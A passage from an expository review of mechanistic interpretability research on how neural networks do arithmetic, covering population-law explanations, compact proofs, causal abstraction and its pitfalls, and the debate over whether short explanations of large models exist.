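The factor ⅔ comes from an integral over u = θ − s, with D = w(a + b − c). ReLU removes everything outside the range of u from −90° to 90°. Inside that range, the product is cos u × cos(D + 2u), which equals ½[cos(D + u) + cos(D + 3u)]. The first term in the brackets integrates to 2 cos D and the second to −⅔ cos D. Half of their sum is ⅔ cos D, which is the clock's score for candidate c multiplied by a constant.

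In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the weights fit this description well. A single frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs, and the output phase was almost exactly double the input phase. The phases were not very evenly spaced, however. In the group for frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases was 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as much variation as randomly placed phases would have. The sum can still approximate the integral if neurons beside wider gaps have larger weights, which makes their rectangles wider.

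The measured error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. To show that the explanation simplifies the MLP, the researchers also derived an upper limit on the error, between 48% and 70%, from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. A limit of 100% would be worthless, since predicting zero for every output would do as well. The limits are much larger than the measured errors because the calculation assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that every rectangle's error is in the same direction.

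The pattern was common but not universal. Of 151 networks trained from different starting weights, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In 82% of the 358 frequency groups in these networks, all the measured errors were below 0.1, whereas predicting zero would give an error of 0.85.

The explanation also covers only part of what the MLP does. ReLU(x) is the sum of |x|/2 and x/2. The x/2 part contributes nothing to the integral, but in the real network it affects the logits through the doubled frequencies. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the logits from the |x|/2 part but fitted the complete logits less well. The error limits therefore do not prove that the whole network adds correctly.

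A population law is especially useful for predicting the effects of damage. For 116 evenly spaced neurons of equal weight, about the number in the frequency-12 group, the integral implies that removing any one neuron rotates the result by less than 4°. Removing a random quarter lowers the scores by about a quarter and typically rotates the result by about 10°. But removing the quarter next to the midpoint on one side rotates it by 63°, about two hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 could come out as 11 instead of 1. Sums with midpoints on the far side of the circle would not change.

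### Proofs as a test of understanding

The error limits for the pizza network follow a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method turns an explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The length of the proof measures how brief the explanation is, and the gap between the guaranteed and the real accuracy shows how much the explanation misses.

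They tried this on 151 small transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, and the head copies what it attends to. Given 12, 40, 38 and 7, it gives about 12 times as much attention to 40 as to 38, so its output is mostly a copy of 40.

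The longest proof does not use this explanation and checks all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the way an attention head averages its inputs to show that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
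| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use more of the explanation, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The network is the same in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions and assume the worst case for whatever this leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention was closer to the simplified version. This supports using the guarantee to measure how accurate an explanation is.

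Many small errors without a known pattern can make such a proof fail. Suppose an explanation describes 100 neurons, and its error for each one raises or lowers the right answer's lead by 0.1. If the directions are random, the total error is typically about 1, so a lead of 3 is safe. But a proof has to allow for all 100 errors lowering the lead, for a total of 10, so it cannot guarantee the answer.

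Errors from successive steps can multiply as well as add. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of the matrices that determine attention with its main component. The error in the attention scores was small, but the worst-case limit on it was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Multiplying out the full matrices would have given the real error, but they wanted to avoid that long calculation. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

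A bag of heuristics would be a hard case for this method. A neuron can be labelled with a rule that it fits only 60% of the time, and a proof would have to assume that thousands of such mismatches all favour the same wrong answer. If the mismatches cancel because there are many of them, the list of rules could correctly describe how the model works and still give no guarantee. A weak guarantee therefore shows that an explanation is incomplete or hard to use in a proof, but not that it is false. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might aim for guarantees about typical rather than worst-case errors.

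Two papers from 2026 show how far the method is from working on large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as writing the proofs, which people have so far done by hand. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used automated solvers to check circuits in a model of GPT-2's size. On a bracket-matching task, the extracted circuit was exact only if it included all 144 attention heads, so it simplified nothing. On a version with quotation marks, a circuit Somani built for the purpose passed with three connections. Somani concludes that at this scale researchers must build an object they can verify. That may be a good way to get a trustworthy component, but it does not explain how the original network does the task.

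### Causal models and mixtures of them

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network implements an algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables that each depend on earlier ones. One algorithm for 2 + 5 + 9 first computes P = 2 + 5 = 7 and then outputs P + 9 = 16. If some part of the network plays the role of P, then replacing its value with its value from a run on 4 + 6 + 1, where P = 10, should make the network answer 10 + 9 = 19.

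This swap, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with a definite prediction for every patch. The network matches the algorithm perfectly only if it gives the algorithm's answer after every swap. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps that succeed, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers usually search for a rotation of the internal vector that makes a few of its new coordinates correspond to P, so P does not have to correspond to particular neurons. They swap those coordinates and then rotate the vector back. The function that converts the vector into the new coordinates is called an alignment map.

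Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this to a GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They tested whether each layer contained the separate numbers, the sum of two of them, or the complete sum. Up to layer 4, they could find all three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. In between, no description of a partial sum worked for all inputs. The sum of the first two numbers worked best, probably because the model has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not to the third.

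A score of 70% in one of these middle layers could mean either that the algorithm is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or that it is a misleading description of all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several simple causal models and assign different inputs to each. In one possible mixture, the network starts by adding the first two numbers when the first number is small, and the last two when it is larger.

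Any input can also be assigned to a trivial model, which includes only the complete sum that the network computes. This model passes every test but doesn't explain the steps that produce the sum. The researchers therefore report both the interchange intervention accuracy of each mixture and its strength, the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial models.

When high accuracy was required, mixtures explained more inputs than any of their component models did alone. The researchers also trained GPT-2 small on 64 logic problems, such as finding the truth value of "not (not X and Y)". With perfect accuracy required, no single model covered more than half of the inputs, while one mixture covered 75% and another 88%. When the required accuracy fell to 80%, all the models, single or mixed, covered every input.

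The main merit of a mixture of models is that it states which inputs each model covers. It would suit a network that handled additions with carries differently from those without. However, the researchers assigned inputs to models one at a time, based on which swaps had succeeded. Some swaps may have succeeded by chance, and the assignments don't show which model applies to a new input. Before a mixture can be used to predict anything about new inputs, it needs a simple rule for assigning inputs to models, tested on inputs that weren't used to find the rule.

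Mixtures of causal models also cover only one kind of distributed computation, in which a network uses different procedures on different inputs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, it uses two pathways on the same sum, one for its approximate size and one for its last digit. A single causal model with two parallel variables describes this better than a mixture of two models.

### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

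A successful swap is good evidence only if the alignment map reads what is already in the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on the map, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different internal vectors.
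- At every layer, some internal vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on placing no limit on how complicated the map can be. Since each input has its own internal vector, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, it can produce an internal vector that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Every test then succeeds because the map has done the computation.

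In practice, a non-linear map matched an algorithm perfectly even to untrained Pythia models, which could not do the name task that others had studied in GPT-2. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect results at every step. With linear maps, the match became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the experiments, though, the maps also worked on held-out examples, so testing on fresh inputs from the same task is not enough protection.

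One remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Circular representations are not an exception, because a linear map can pick out a circle's two coordinates. The restriction is therefore reasonable for the arithmetic studied in this field.

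It doesn't remove the problem completely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Parasite Features* with an example about carrying. They looked for a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that records whether adding the units digits produces a carry, as it does in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model used such a variable, copying its value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

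Such swaps often worked with a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. But the map had joined two unrelated directions in the internal vector. One separates problems with a carry from problems without one, and the other makes the model's answer 10 higher or lower. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which are unrelated to carrying.

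Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model does not need the dimensions that the map used, since the researchers acknowledge that other components may have compensated. The result also doesn't show whether the model represents a carry somewhere else.

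In Pythia-1B, the researchers found an even odder map, which made the gender of a sentence's subject determine whether the verb was singular or plural: "the man" went with "is" and "the woman" with "are". English has no such rule, and no competent model would use it. A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore needs more support than successful swaps. Removing the supposed variable should harm the network's performance, and the direction that carries the information should be the one that normally changes the output.

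### Whether short explanations exist

All five forms assume that a reasonably short explanation exists. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this as a working assumption of the field, namely that features and circuits together implement algorithms that people can at least partly understand.

In the AI Frontiers commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a large model's behaviour probably cannot be captured in an explanation short enough for a person to understand. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a kilobyte of explanation, about a paragraph. They reason that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could have been far smaller. Much of its size is needed for cases that no simple rule covers, and these cases are often where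 the risks lie. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule.

This argument has a mathematical version. A large network has far more possible settings of its weights than there are one-page descriptions, so most settings cannot have a one-page description of their own. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) similarly concludes that we should not expect succinct algorithms for generic settings of a network's weights. But training does not choose weights at random. The pizza network has roughly 180,000 weights, yet a few frequencies and one integral describe most of its computation. This example also gives us less reason to infer from a network's size that its computation is complex, because training can produce a network much larger than its task requires.

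Exceptions sometimes follow from the short description itself. The pizza formula identifies the pairs of numbers on which a single circle fails. The account of addition as combining an estimate of the sum's size with its last digit implies errors of 10 when the estimate is off by more than 5.

These examples are narrow, however, and the commentary is about whole models. Nobody has found a description of multiplication and division in language models as short as the integral, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect a long list of loosely related rules. They also cite poor practical results. Researchers spent months finding components for one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, and these components did worse when the format changed slightly. Addition in Llama 3 8B is more encouraging, since the model uses many of the same neurons for problems written in symbols, words and code. Potts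 (2025) disputes the general pessimism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* and argues that the number of successes is rising fast.

A more modest position is that a partial explanation can be good enough for a particular purpose. You don't need to know what every neuron does to predict that GPT-J's wrong answers will often be off by 10, but you may need to know almost everything that could cause a certain mistake to guarantee that a model never makes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a partial explanation may cover only one of several mechanisms that produce a behaviour, and that even a mechanism that passes causal tests may not give reliable control over the behaviour. The position is persuasive as long as researchers specify the purpose and the inputs. The strength score of Pîslar and colleagues requires them to specify the inputs.

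Others expect explanations to become shorter once researchers divide networks into better parts. Gauderis and colleagues propose restructuring a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes, and they derive conditions under which this shortens explanations. The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B give this view some support, since grouping them by period reveals six regular cycles.

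Automatic methods have not yet identified a single best way to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders re-describe a network's activity with a small number of active features, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the same activity can be divided in other ways. The problem remains when researchers compare simplified versions of circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several alignments can connect the same two causal models.

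Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a sentence and its paraphrase activate the same features. They used sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five language models and searched for paraphrases that changed the 20 most active features. They measured overlap between the original's top 20 and the paraphrase's as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and method, and rewording the whole sentence reduced it to between 0.13 and 0.54.

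These cases are deliberately difficult, and the features are not solely at fault, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token after 21% of the one-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to copy the model more closely under such changes, which lowered the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove survival for only two or three of the top 20 features. Better units may well exist, but a feature with a readable label is not necessarily one.

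The disagreement is partly about scale. The AI Frontiers commentary recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits. The helix and the integral already describe such patterns, although they came from mechanistic research. Both work because a short formula can express something the neurons have in common.

What neurons have in common is a better guide to the right form of explanation than how many there are. When they differ only in a phase or a period, a population law is shorter and more informative than a list of neurons. When they have nothing in common, a list may be the best anyone can do. When a network treats groups of inputs differently, a mixture can represent those differences.

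| Form | Accuracy about the process | Coverage of inputs | Brevity | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted list of rules | Good for many single neurons, weak on how they work together | All four operations, but mostly problems with correct answers | Poor | Good for removing groups of neurons, weak for particular errors |
| Low-dimensional geometry | Good for how the model represents numbers, weaker for the calculation | Mainly addition of small numbers | Very good | Good for errors of 10, mixed for edits to the circles |
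| Abstract algorithm | Good for structure that networks share | All inputs, in many small networks | Very good | Good for general trends, weak for damage to one network |
| Population law | Very good for part of the MLP | All inputs, in small networks that fit the pattern | Very good | Precise for removing neurons, but needs more testing |
| Mixture of causal models | Good only with restricted maps and further checks | Explicit, and often incomplete | Falls with each added model | Good for swaps within a group, weak for new inputs |
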